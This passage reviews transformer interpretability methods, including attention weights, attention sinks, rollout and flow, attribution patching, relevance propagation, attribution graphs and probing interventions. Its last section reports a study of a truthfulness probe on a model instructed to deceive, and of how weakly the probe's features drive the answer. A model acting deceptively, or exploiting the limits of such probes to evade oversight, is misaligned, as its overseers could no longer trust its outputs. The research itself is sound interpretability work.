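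Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether the explanation must be faithful, describing what the network actually relied on, or only plausible, giving a reasonable account. Finding the flows that drive a task requires faithfulness, and their reply offers only limited support for using attention weights that way. It shows that the weights are not arbitrary, but a word can be useful to a second network even if the first did not rely on it.

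### What carries over to transformers

All three 2019 papers studied a single attention layer, and Serrano and Smith warn that attention with many heads may behave differently. Brunner and colleagues showed that the objection based on alternative weights still holds mathematically. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that weights inserted by hand don't belong to the model also still holds.

Replacing learned attention weights with equal ones would be a harsher control in a transformer. The recurrent models lost little performance without their learned weights because the recurrent network had already moved information between words. In a transformer, only the attention heads do this.

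Attention weights are a weaker guide to which input tokens matter after the first layer, because later layers attend to vectors that already combine several tokens. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, and measured each input token's importance by replacing the tokens one at a time with a blank. Attention in the first layer had a rank correlation of 0.69 with importance, but in layers two to four the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.10.

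Researchers who want to correct attention weights without intervening in the model mainly do so by accounting for what a head copies or by tracing the weights back through earlier layers.

### Adding the length of the value vector

Kobayashi and colleagues score each source token by the length of its contribution to the head's output. If $f(x_i)$ is the value vector of token $i$ after the head's output matrix has converted it, the score is

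$$\text{score}_i = \lVert \alpha_i f(x_i) \rVert$$

For a layer with several heads, the method sums the token's contributions across the heads before measuring the length of the total, so opposite contributions cancel as they do in the model.

In the three-token example from the beginning, leaving out the output matrix, this gives A a score of 0.08 and B and C scores of 0.30 each. A's low score corrects the false impression given by its 80% share of the attention. But the score can't distinguish B, which the task uses, from C, which it ignores, because it measures only length, not direction.

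The correction matters more for some tokens than for others. Across the heads of BERT, the length of $f(x)$ typically lay within 22% of the head's average, so weight and score roughly agree for most tokens. They differ more for special markers, punctuation and common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while their attention weights were unrelated to rarity (0.06). BERT thus reduces the contribution of words such as "the" through their values, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show.

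Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the score on a German-to-English translation model. They paired each English word the model had just read with the German word that had the highest weight or score, and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with scores, against 28.4% for an established alignment program. When they instead paired the German word with the English word about to be produced, the layer with the largest scores had an error rate of 83.0%. The size of a contribution therefore didn't show which of the two English words it related to. A reference alignment also records which words a translator would connect, so a low error rate makes the score plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model's computation.

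### Attention sinks

Kobayashi and colleagues take up Clark and colleagues' suggestion that BERT's heads attend to the separator token when nothing in the text is relevant to their function. A head would need such a default because softmax weights depend only on the differences between match scores. If every score falls by the same amount, the weights don't change, so a head can't ignore all tokens by matching none of them. With 1,000 equally poor matches, each token gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of their values to the residual stream.

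Suppose we add one token with a match score 10 higher than the others and a value vector close to zero. Its weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+1000)$, or about 0.96. The other 1,000 tokens share the remaining 0.04, and the head's output shrinks to about 1/23 of its previous size. The added token is an attention sink. In language models, sinks are mostly among the first few tokens, and the very first is visible from every later position. *Surgery* (2026) describes sinks as ubiquitous in both small and large language models.

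A head that sends nearly all its weight to a sink is inactive for that input, but it may retrieve important information when the model processes a different text. Guo and colleagues call such heads active-dormant. A heatmap averaged over many texts hides this behavior, because a head that is usually inactive looks like one that always attends to the first token.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that sinks are necessary for trigger-conditional tasks, in which a model has to respond when a certain token appears. A sink would help, for example, a head that must copy content when the trigger is present and add nothing when it is absent. The content tokens need non-zero values so that the head can copy them. Without the trigger, the attention weights still sum to 1, so the output can only be zero if the values happen to cancel or the weight goes to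 a token whose value is zero. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sinks to a single circuit, a group of components that work together.

Newer designs give heads another way to stay silent. *Surgery* lists several that aim to improve models by removing sinks, including gated attention, by Qiu and colleagues (2025), and Softpick. A gate multiplies everything a head has gathered by a number $g$ between 0 and 1:

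$$z = g \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

When the gate $g$ is near zero, the head adds almost nothing whatever its weights are, so it no longer needs a sink. Softpick replaces softmax with a function whose weights can be exactly zero and don't have to sum to 1. With either change, the weights alone are still not enough to tell what a head passes on. A gated head may give one word a weight of 0.9 and pass on almost none of it, so a reader of its heatmap also has to know $g$.

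A sink contributes little content but can still have a function, as token A did in the example by keeping the other weights low. If the sink disappears, its weight of 0.96 goes to tokens that are not useful to the head. Clark and colleagues found that changing the attention to BERT's separator did not affect the model's predictions of hidden words. This may mean that BERT tolerates modest changes of this kind, or that the content the heads would take from other tokens does little harm.

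Limiting what heads mix in may itself be useful. Every head that averages over positions makes the vectors at those positions more alike, and Lee and Clark cite several analyses in which the vectors grow more similar with each layer of attention. Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks keep a model from mixing too much. If so, the attention a sink receives helps drive the task even though the sink's content does not, and norm-weighting would miss this because it scores only content.

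### Following the weights through several layers

Norm-weighting describes one layer at a time. Abnar and Zuidema's two methods instead trace attention back to the input tokens. Both begin by allowing for the residual stream. They average the heads in a layer into one table of weights, $W$, and mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a position keeping what it has:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} W + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

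*Attention rollout* treats each entry of $A$ as the share of information that passes along a connection. The share along a path is the product of its entries, and the total for an input token is the sum over all paths. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives these totals.

The earlier relay example shows how this works. In the second layer, the last token's attention weights are 0.01 on an early token, 0.60 on a middle token and 0.39 on itself. In the first layer, the middle token's weights are 0.70 on the early token and 0.30 on itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. Rollout halves the weights between different tokens to account for the residual stream. The direct path to the early token then contributes 0.005, and the path through the middle token contributes 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. The early token's total is 0.11, eleven times its direct weight.

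*Attention flow* treats the entries as capacities and calculates the maximum flow between an input token and the final position. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) states the two rules: the flow through a connection can't exceed its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate node must leave it. A path's capacity is its smallest entry, rather than the product of its entries. The path through the middle token can carry 0.30, and the early token scores 0.305 in total. The middle token scores 0.30, so attention flow rates the two almost equally, while rollout gives the middle token 0.195 and the early one 0.11.

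On the verb task, both methods agreed with the blanking test much better than raw attention did in all layers but the first:

| Rank correlation with blanking | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

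This case is easy because the subject of the sentence largely determines the answer. In a compact version of BERT that classifies sentiment, Abnar and Zuidema found that final-layer scores correlated with gradients at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. Correcting raw attention with either method made almost no difference on this task.

Both methods also inherit the faults of attention weights. They leave out the value vectors, so they count the weight on an attention sink as information, and multiplying by the next layer's weights carries that error forward. They also can't show whether a token supports or opposes an answer. In "the article on NNP large systems", where the verb should be singular, both gave high scores to "article" but also to "systems", which favors the wrong verb form. Both also assume that the residual stream contributes half, regardless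 of the vectors' actual sizes.

Abnar and Zuidema tested models in which every token can attend to every other, and they warn that language models need a correction. In a language model, more positions can attend to early tokens than to later ones, so more paths lead back to the early tokens. With three tokens and two layers in which every position divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it, rollout gives the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24 at the last position, although no head is biased toward either.

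Attention flow also takes more computation than rollout. The computation for rollout grows with the square of the number of tokens, and for attention flow with the fourth power, so doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation for attention flow by sixteen. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) develops the idea further, using maximum flow to attribute a transformer's output to its inputs.

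### Influence that the direct weight omits

Lee and Clark's analysis of runways, the indirect routes between two tokens, helps to show what rollout measures. They prove a limit on how strongly the vector at a destination $d$ can respond to a small change in the vector at a source $s$, $r$ layers earlier:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_d}{\partial h_s} \right\rVert \le C^r \left( \prod_{t} (I + A_t) \right)_{ds}$$

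Here $A_t$ is the table of attention weights in layer $t$, without the halving, and $C$ is a constant for the network. Rollout multiplies the same matrices, each divided by 2, so over a given number of layers it ranks the source tokens exactly as this limit does, if both use the same tables of weights. A high rollout score means that the weights allow a token to have a strong influence, but the token may have none.

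Lee and Clark also identify content that leaves no trace in the weights. Suppose earlier layers have added the same vector to every position, and that it shifts every key by $c$ and every value by $w$. Each match score $q \cdot k_i$ then rises by the same amount, $q \cdot c$, so the attention weights stay the same. But because the weights sum to 1, the output becomes

$$\sum_i \alpha_i (v_i + w) = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i + w$$

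and the shared content passes through in full. Only differences between positions can affect the weights. If early layers had spread an applicant's postcode evenly over the whole form, every later head would pass it on, and its heatmap would be the same as if the postcode were not there. Real layers won't spread information perfectly evenly, but the closer they come, the less the weights reveal.

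Lee and Clark worry mostly about irrelevant content that accumulates in this way. To address this, they modified a transformer to lower a token's weight if the token resembles the position just before the destination, on the theory that its content has probably already arrived indirectly. The model then rescales the weights. They trained models of 50 million to 750 million parameters with and without the change.

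The clearest gain came when the models had to find a five-digit number hidden in a text longer than any they had trained on. After training on texts of 1,024 tokens, the standard model found the number in texts of 1,280 tokens less than 20% of the time, and the modified model more than 60%. At the training length, the modification reduced the loss in ordinary language modelling by only about 0.02, and it made training 31% slower.

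This experiment supports the idea that indirect routes affect performance, particularly in long texts. It is weaker evidence for the specific explanation proposed, because comparing tokens with the average of all preceding positions worked about as well as comparing them with the position just before. It also changes how a model learns, so it doesn't measure which indirect flows an ordinary model uses.

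### A test with planted answers

The studies discussed so far judge attention against gradients, deletion or human alignments, each of which can also be wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) avoid this problem by modifying the dataset so that they know in advance which features matter.

An experimenter can relabel film reviews at random and then insert a particular word into every review labeled positive, so that no other word predicts the label. A model that does well on fresh reviews prepared in the same way must be using the planted word, however the information travels inside it, and a heatmap that highlights other words instead is wrong. The experimenter doesn't have to choose between deleting with and without rescaling, because the data alone determine which word matters.

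Zhou and colleagues applied their procedure to attention weights, to saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input, and to rationales, the short extracts that some models select before they predict. They report several deficiencies in these methods, which they see as further evidence against relying on them with ordinary data. They recommend that developers test new attribution methods against known answers before deploying them.

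A planted word is unusually easy to find because it is the only evidence for the label, whereas an ordinary review may express the same opinion in several places. Failing to find it is therefore strong evidence against a method, while finding it is weaker evidence in the method's favour. The bank's auditor could train a copy of the lending model on records in which the postcode alone decides the outcome, then check whether the attention weights reveal it. If they didn't, the auditor would have good reason not to trust them on the real model. Even if they did, the real model might pass the postcode along by a different route.

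## Tracing contributions with gradients and decompositions

Even a corrected map of attention leaves out the feed-forward networks and doesn't show whether each token counted for or against the answer. Other methods start from a number at the output and trace contributions backwards through every part that helped compute it. They differ mainly in how they divide credit among inputs that are combined.

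### Paths through BERT

Gradients can trace influence one step at a time. If raising an input x by one unit raises a hidden value h by 0.5, and raising h by one unit raises the output by 2, then x influences the output through h at a rate of 0.5 × 2 = 1. By the chain rule, the influence along a path is the product of the rates at each step, and a token's total influence is the sum over all its paths. Unlike a product of attention weights, this product can be negative.

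In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to sentences with a missing verb. They traced the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They used integrated gradients, which averages each gradient over a line of inputs running from a blank token to the real word, because a single gradient can be close to zero for an important word if the output has levelled off at that point.

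A ten-word sentence has a million paths through six layers, and at least 100 billion if each step can use a different attention head. Lu and colleagues therefore used a greedy search. For each word, they chose the position in each layer that carried the most influence, and then the best attention head or skip connection for each step. A skip connection is the part of the residual stream that copies a vector to the next layer at the same position. The search takes little compute but can miss the strongest path.

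Skip connections made up 75.4% of the chosen components, about three times as many as attention heads. Lu and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone can't characterise the flow of information. Attention can still be essential when a path consists mostly of skip connections. In a six-layer model, a path that moves from subject to verb once uses five skip connections and one head, so it is 83% skip connections, but the answer depends on that head. Lu and colleagues found nearly this pattern, with information about the subject staying at the subject's position until a single head in the last layer moved it.

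In the grammar tasks, the head on the chosen path had the largest attention weight between those two positions 46% to 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Attention weights were therefore a useful but often wrong hint about which head carried the influence.

To test the paths, Lu and colleagues kept only the positions on the paths of helpful words and set all others to zero. On sentences with a second noun between subject and verb, the reduced model chose the right verb 96% of the time, as often as the full model. When they kept the same number of positions but chose the paths by attention weight, accuracy was 61%, and with random paths it was 55%. The finer paths, which also specified heads and skip connections, reached 70%. Replacing each skip connection with all eight heads of its layer lowered accuracy to 50%, which is chance level.

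For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", however, the reduced model did better than the full one, scoring 99% against 73% when the pronoun had to match in gender. This is probably because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which words were helpful. Where BERT was wrong, they kept the parts that favoured the right answer and deleted those that had outweighed them. The test therefore shows that these paths can produce correct answers, but it overstates how well they reproduce what BERT does.

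### Estimating many patches at once

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every component, and GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads and many thousands of connections between components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let $a$ be an activation on the original input, $a'$ the same activation on the contrast input, and $m$ the measure of performance. Then

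$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

where $\nabla_a m$ is the gradient of the measure with respect to the activation. One run on each input supplies every $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats the network as a straight line between the two activations.

The three-token example shows where this goes wrong. Token A takes 80% of the attention and adds nothing to the readout of 0.3, so the gradient of the readout with respect to A's match score is 0.8 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.24. If a patch lowers that score by 3, the formula predicts that the readout will rise by 0.72, but it actually rises by 0.95. If the patch lowers the score by 10, the formula predicts a rise of 2.40, but the actual rise is 1.20. The second prediction is too high because A's weight is nearly zero long before its score has fallen by 10,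 and lowering the score further barely changes the readout.

The integrated-gradients variant averages the gradient along the way:

$$m(a') - m(a) = (a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a m\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\, dt$$

This is exact when a single activation changes alone. In the example, averaging over five evenly spaced points gives 1.23, close to the true 1.20. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies the idea to whole circuits by averaging gradients at points between the two inputs, so that all connections share the same few passes. The result is again an approximation, because all the activations change together.

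Attribution patching includes the effect of changes in attention, since the gradient passes through the softmax. But even a perfect estimate of patching's results would, like patching itself, depend on the contrast input and give low scores to components that can replace each other.

### Building a route from the top down

*Information Flow Routes* needs neither a contrast input nor a gradient. At every point in a transformer, the running vector is a sum of incoming vectors, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, each from an attention head's link to one token, a feed-forward network or the residual stream. The method scores each incoming vector by how close it is to the sum:

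$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives shares that sum to 1. The algorithm starts from the last position's final vector and keeps each incoming edge whose share exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.01 and 0.04. It then repeats this step at the other end of each edge it kept.

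In the three-token example, the contributions of A, B and C have proximities of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.30, so their shares are 12%, 44% and 44%. Like the length-based scores of Kobayashi and colleagues, these shares don't distinguish B from C, even though the task ignores C. The method gives a score of zero to any vector that points against the sum. The route could therefore omit a head that cancels part of a wrong answer, even if removing that head would change the prediction.

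The researchers compared the routes with circuits that others had found by patching GPT-2 Small. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes for this task consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but also included several others that were active on almost every prompt. Those extra heads dropped out when the researchers subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The method processed a batch of 50 examples in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes reported for ACDC, an automated form of patching.

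Agreement with patching is weaker support than it seems, because patching results depend on the contrast input. Hanna and colleagues studied a task in which the model completes a war's end date with a year later than the start year, and their contrast input used a start year ending in 01. *Information Flow Routes* found the same heads at work on both the original and contrast inputs, because the end year still has to be larger than 01. When the start year ended in 00, those heads became less important.

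Applying the method to different kinds of text shows how much importance depends on the task. In Llama 2-7B, the heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on ordinary web text, so averaging over general text would have made them look unimportant.

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) also measure flow by size in their tool, *InTraVisTo*. They divide the flow at each layer in proportion to the lengths of the vectors, and between tokens by attention averaged over heads. They examined Mistral-7B as it reversed a string of digits and wrote a 3 where an 8 belonged. One late feed-forward network had promoted the correct digit, but the size of its flow didn't single it out: its share was 1.7%, while the other shares in that layer were at least 1.8%. When they inserted the vector for 8 before the mistake, the model wrote the digits in the right order, followed by an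 extra 3.

### Sharing out relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards through the layers, so that the inputs' relevance scores add up to the output score. In a layer that only adds and scales, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to a sum of 8, and the sum has a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1.

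Attention is harder because a head multiplies weights by values. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. Another, AttnLRP, gives half to the values and half to the weights, then uses a first-order approximation of the softmax to pass the weights' half back to the queries and keys. Either variant needs one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out needs a run for every token.

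*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting a product's score equally between its two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 receives 12 and the others 6 each. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one of the three numbers to zero removes the whole 24. In two equivalent networks trained on handwritten digits, AttnLRP's scores correlated at only 0.79 with each other and hardly at all with leave-one-out scores. These networks had no softmax, and in a real transformer the softmax prevents such a simple regrouping.

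You and colleagues then tested BERT on the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). The table shows the correlation with leave-one-out and the result of a deletion test. In that test, they deleted words one way starting with the least relevant and the other way starting with the most relevant, then measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means a better ranking.

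| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On single sentences, holding the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. This is surprising because You and colleagues removed words by masking them, which rescales the other weights, so leave-one-out includes changes in attention that CP-LRP ignores. They blame AttnLRP's softmax step, particularly its first-order approximation, which is inaccurate for large changes, much as attribution patching was in the example above. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers.

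Leave-one-out may not be the right standard, however. On full reviews, both forms of LRP produced about twice the deletion gap of leave-one-out, so their rankings better predicted the effect of removing many words. Because long reviews repeat themselves, a low correlation with leave-one-out can mean that a method is wrong, or that it gives credit to evidence that also appears elsewhere in the review.

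### Attribution graphs

So far, the units of analysis have been words, vectors and heads, each of which takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) look for smaller units. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward networks using *features*. A feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a word beginning with D. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

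The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its normalised error in reproducing the feed-forward output was 21.7%. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the feed-forward networks with such features left the most likely next token unchanged half the time. The test excluded prompts on which the model was very confident, which made a match harder.

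For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues close the gap artificially. They add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", and freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their original values. The altered model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and one feature's effect on another becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of all routes from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4 contributes 1.2 to the target. The contributions, including those of the error nodes, add up to the target's input. The resulting network of features is the attribution graph. A graph can have millions of edges, so the method discards nodes and edges with little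 influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The final 8 would make sense if the model were adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation between last digit and size more than any exact account of the arithmetic.

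Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of the earlier feature's influence on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predicted effects also matched actual ones fairly well one layer after a change, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. The case studies are coarser tests, because the researchers usually changed groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. Error nodes sometimes account for almost all the activity, as they did on the text of a scrambled request to write malware. The model refused the request, but the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

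Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, have since replicated and extended it.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph treats attention weights as constants, so it can show what a head carried to a position but not why the head attended there. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that the model found that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list and omits the step where the model identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this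 omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

If the readout were the target, token A would have no edge in such a graph, because its only effect was to keep B's weight low. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suggest it works mainly by changing where heads attend. They also kept attention frozen during their feature experiments, so those experiments could not reveal this influence either. If an applicant's postcode affected only which line of the form a later head attended to, the bank's auditor would find no edge from the postcode to the decision.

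Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. If the residual-stream vectors at the receiving and source positions are each a sum of features, the match score between them is a sum over pairs of features:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i^\top W f_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of features at the receiving and source positions, $f_i$ and $f_j$ are their directions, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs for one score. The researchers sort these pairs by size and inspect them by hand.

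They also need to know which heads carried a given edge. The number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they extract features from the residual stream at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. Each head's share of an edge is then its attention weight times a term for the content it copies. But this makes the steps through the feed-forward networks nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied.

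For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded to a feature on "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing that feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of all heads made the model predict generic aunts' names. Kamath and colleagues needed so many heads because other heads compensated. When they froze the remaining attention weights, fewer than half as many were enough. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. According to the graph, that feature arises from features for 1945 as the year the war ended and from features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so they could not trace the mechanism further.

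Their clearest example compares two questions, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Much the same generic features on "banana" fed into the answer in both versions, and no difference between them explained why the answer was "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. But different heads carried these features. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it did not. When Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed to "No". Where the heads attended was therefore focal for this task, and tracing only the copied content would have missed it.

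Pairs of features explain a match score, but the softmax still has to turn match scores into attention weights. Because the softmax responds only to differences between scores, a pair that adds 3 to the score of every token changes no weight, even though it may be the largest term in the list. To explain why a head attends to one token, a researcher also has to look at the scores of competing tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the competitors that matter. They also leave aside the effect of word order.

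Other work tries to find what an attention head responds to without first training a large set of features. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional signals that parts of the model write into tokens and that attention heads then read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits match scores into contributions from a few identified features, such as a word's category, and reports how much of each score they leave unexplained. Without that remainder, a reader can mistake a short list of plausible features for a full explanation.

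A label based on how an attention head behaves on one prompt may not fit the head in general. In 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, introduced a tool called HeadVis for examining heads over many texts, partly because heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specialised dataset.

### Tests with a reference circuit

All these comparisons use another fallible method as the standard. To get a reliable standard, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program directly into transformer weights, so the researcher knows what every head is for. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method may succeed on them because so little irrelevant information is present.

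*InterpBench*, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), aims for more realistic models. It trains transformers so that chosen components follow the steps of a known program, and penalises any effect of the other components on the output. The other components can still be active, but they are incidental by design, so a tracing method that includes them is verifiably wrong.

Ordinary language models have no such answer key, so the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scores a proposed circuit by intervention. It keeps the connections a method ranks highest, replaces the activity on all others with activity from a contrast input, and measures how much of the model's performance remains at different circuit sizes. The tasks include the "Mary and John" sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Attribution patching, especially with integrated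 gradients, and methods that learn which connections to keep were among the best.

This ranking somewhat favours attribution patching, because the method estimates the effect of swapping in activity from a contrast input, and the benchmark scores circuits by making that kind of swap. The ranking is good evidence that gradients can predict the results of such experiments with little compute, but it could change if the discarded connections were replaced with something else, such as zeros or average activity.

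## Experiments that cut or replace an information flow

Researchers usually determine whether information drives a task by intervening, because observation alone can't distinguish a signal the network uses from a spare copy it doesn't use, as in the XOR network. But an intervention also puts the network in a state it wasn't trained to handle, so it can make a flow look focal when the intact model doesn't rely on it (a false positive) or incidental when the intact model does (a false negative).

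### Information a model holds but does not use

Interventions became popular partly because probes produce so many false positives. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to read tense from the models' sentence vectors. For one recurrent model, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where chance was 50%. It was right 82.9% of the time when the model had trained on the same number of examples in mixed tenses.

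Much of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When the models started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63% in both versions, still above chance. In an artificial task, models had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse on models with shorter vectors, so spare capacity may let incidental information persist.

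Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's vectors to see whether BERT still predicted words correctly. They trained a linear classifier to read the property and deleted the direction it relied on from every vector. They repeated both steps on the resulting vectors until no new classifier could beat guessing the most common label.

A probe of BERT could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When BERT could see the words it had to predict, its accuracy stayed at 94% after the researchers removed this information. When they hid those words, as in BERT's training, the removal lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries very slightly when the words are hidden, and not when they are visible. It may also have used them in earlier layers,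 before the point where the researchers removed them.

Removing information about grammatical relations between words lowered accuracy from 94% to 7%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 12%. The method had deleted 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries, so little information of any kind remained.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the rest. LEACE also deletes few directions, and provably prevents any linear classifier from reading the property afterwards. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after each removal, with the result for removing equally many random directions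 in brackets. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94.1% correctly.

| Property removed | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the original method, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT used those two properties. With the gentler methods, targeted deletions did more damage than random ones, but the properties looked much less important. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 85 percentage points with the original method, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

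*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) says an intervention should be complete, removing all of the target property, and selective, changing nothing else. Incomplete removal produces false negatives because the model can use what is left, while unselective removal produces false positives. All three methods in the table remove only what a linear classifier can read, so a nonlinear layer might still recover the property.

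Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B as the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They split the model's activations into features and ranked them separately by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly gradients linked them to the answer. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

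Removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the answer changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. This comparison favours the shared features because the researchers had selected them for their influence on the answer. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. So the probe-only features still had a weak effect on the answer, at least for this one probe in one model.

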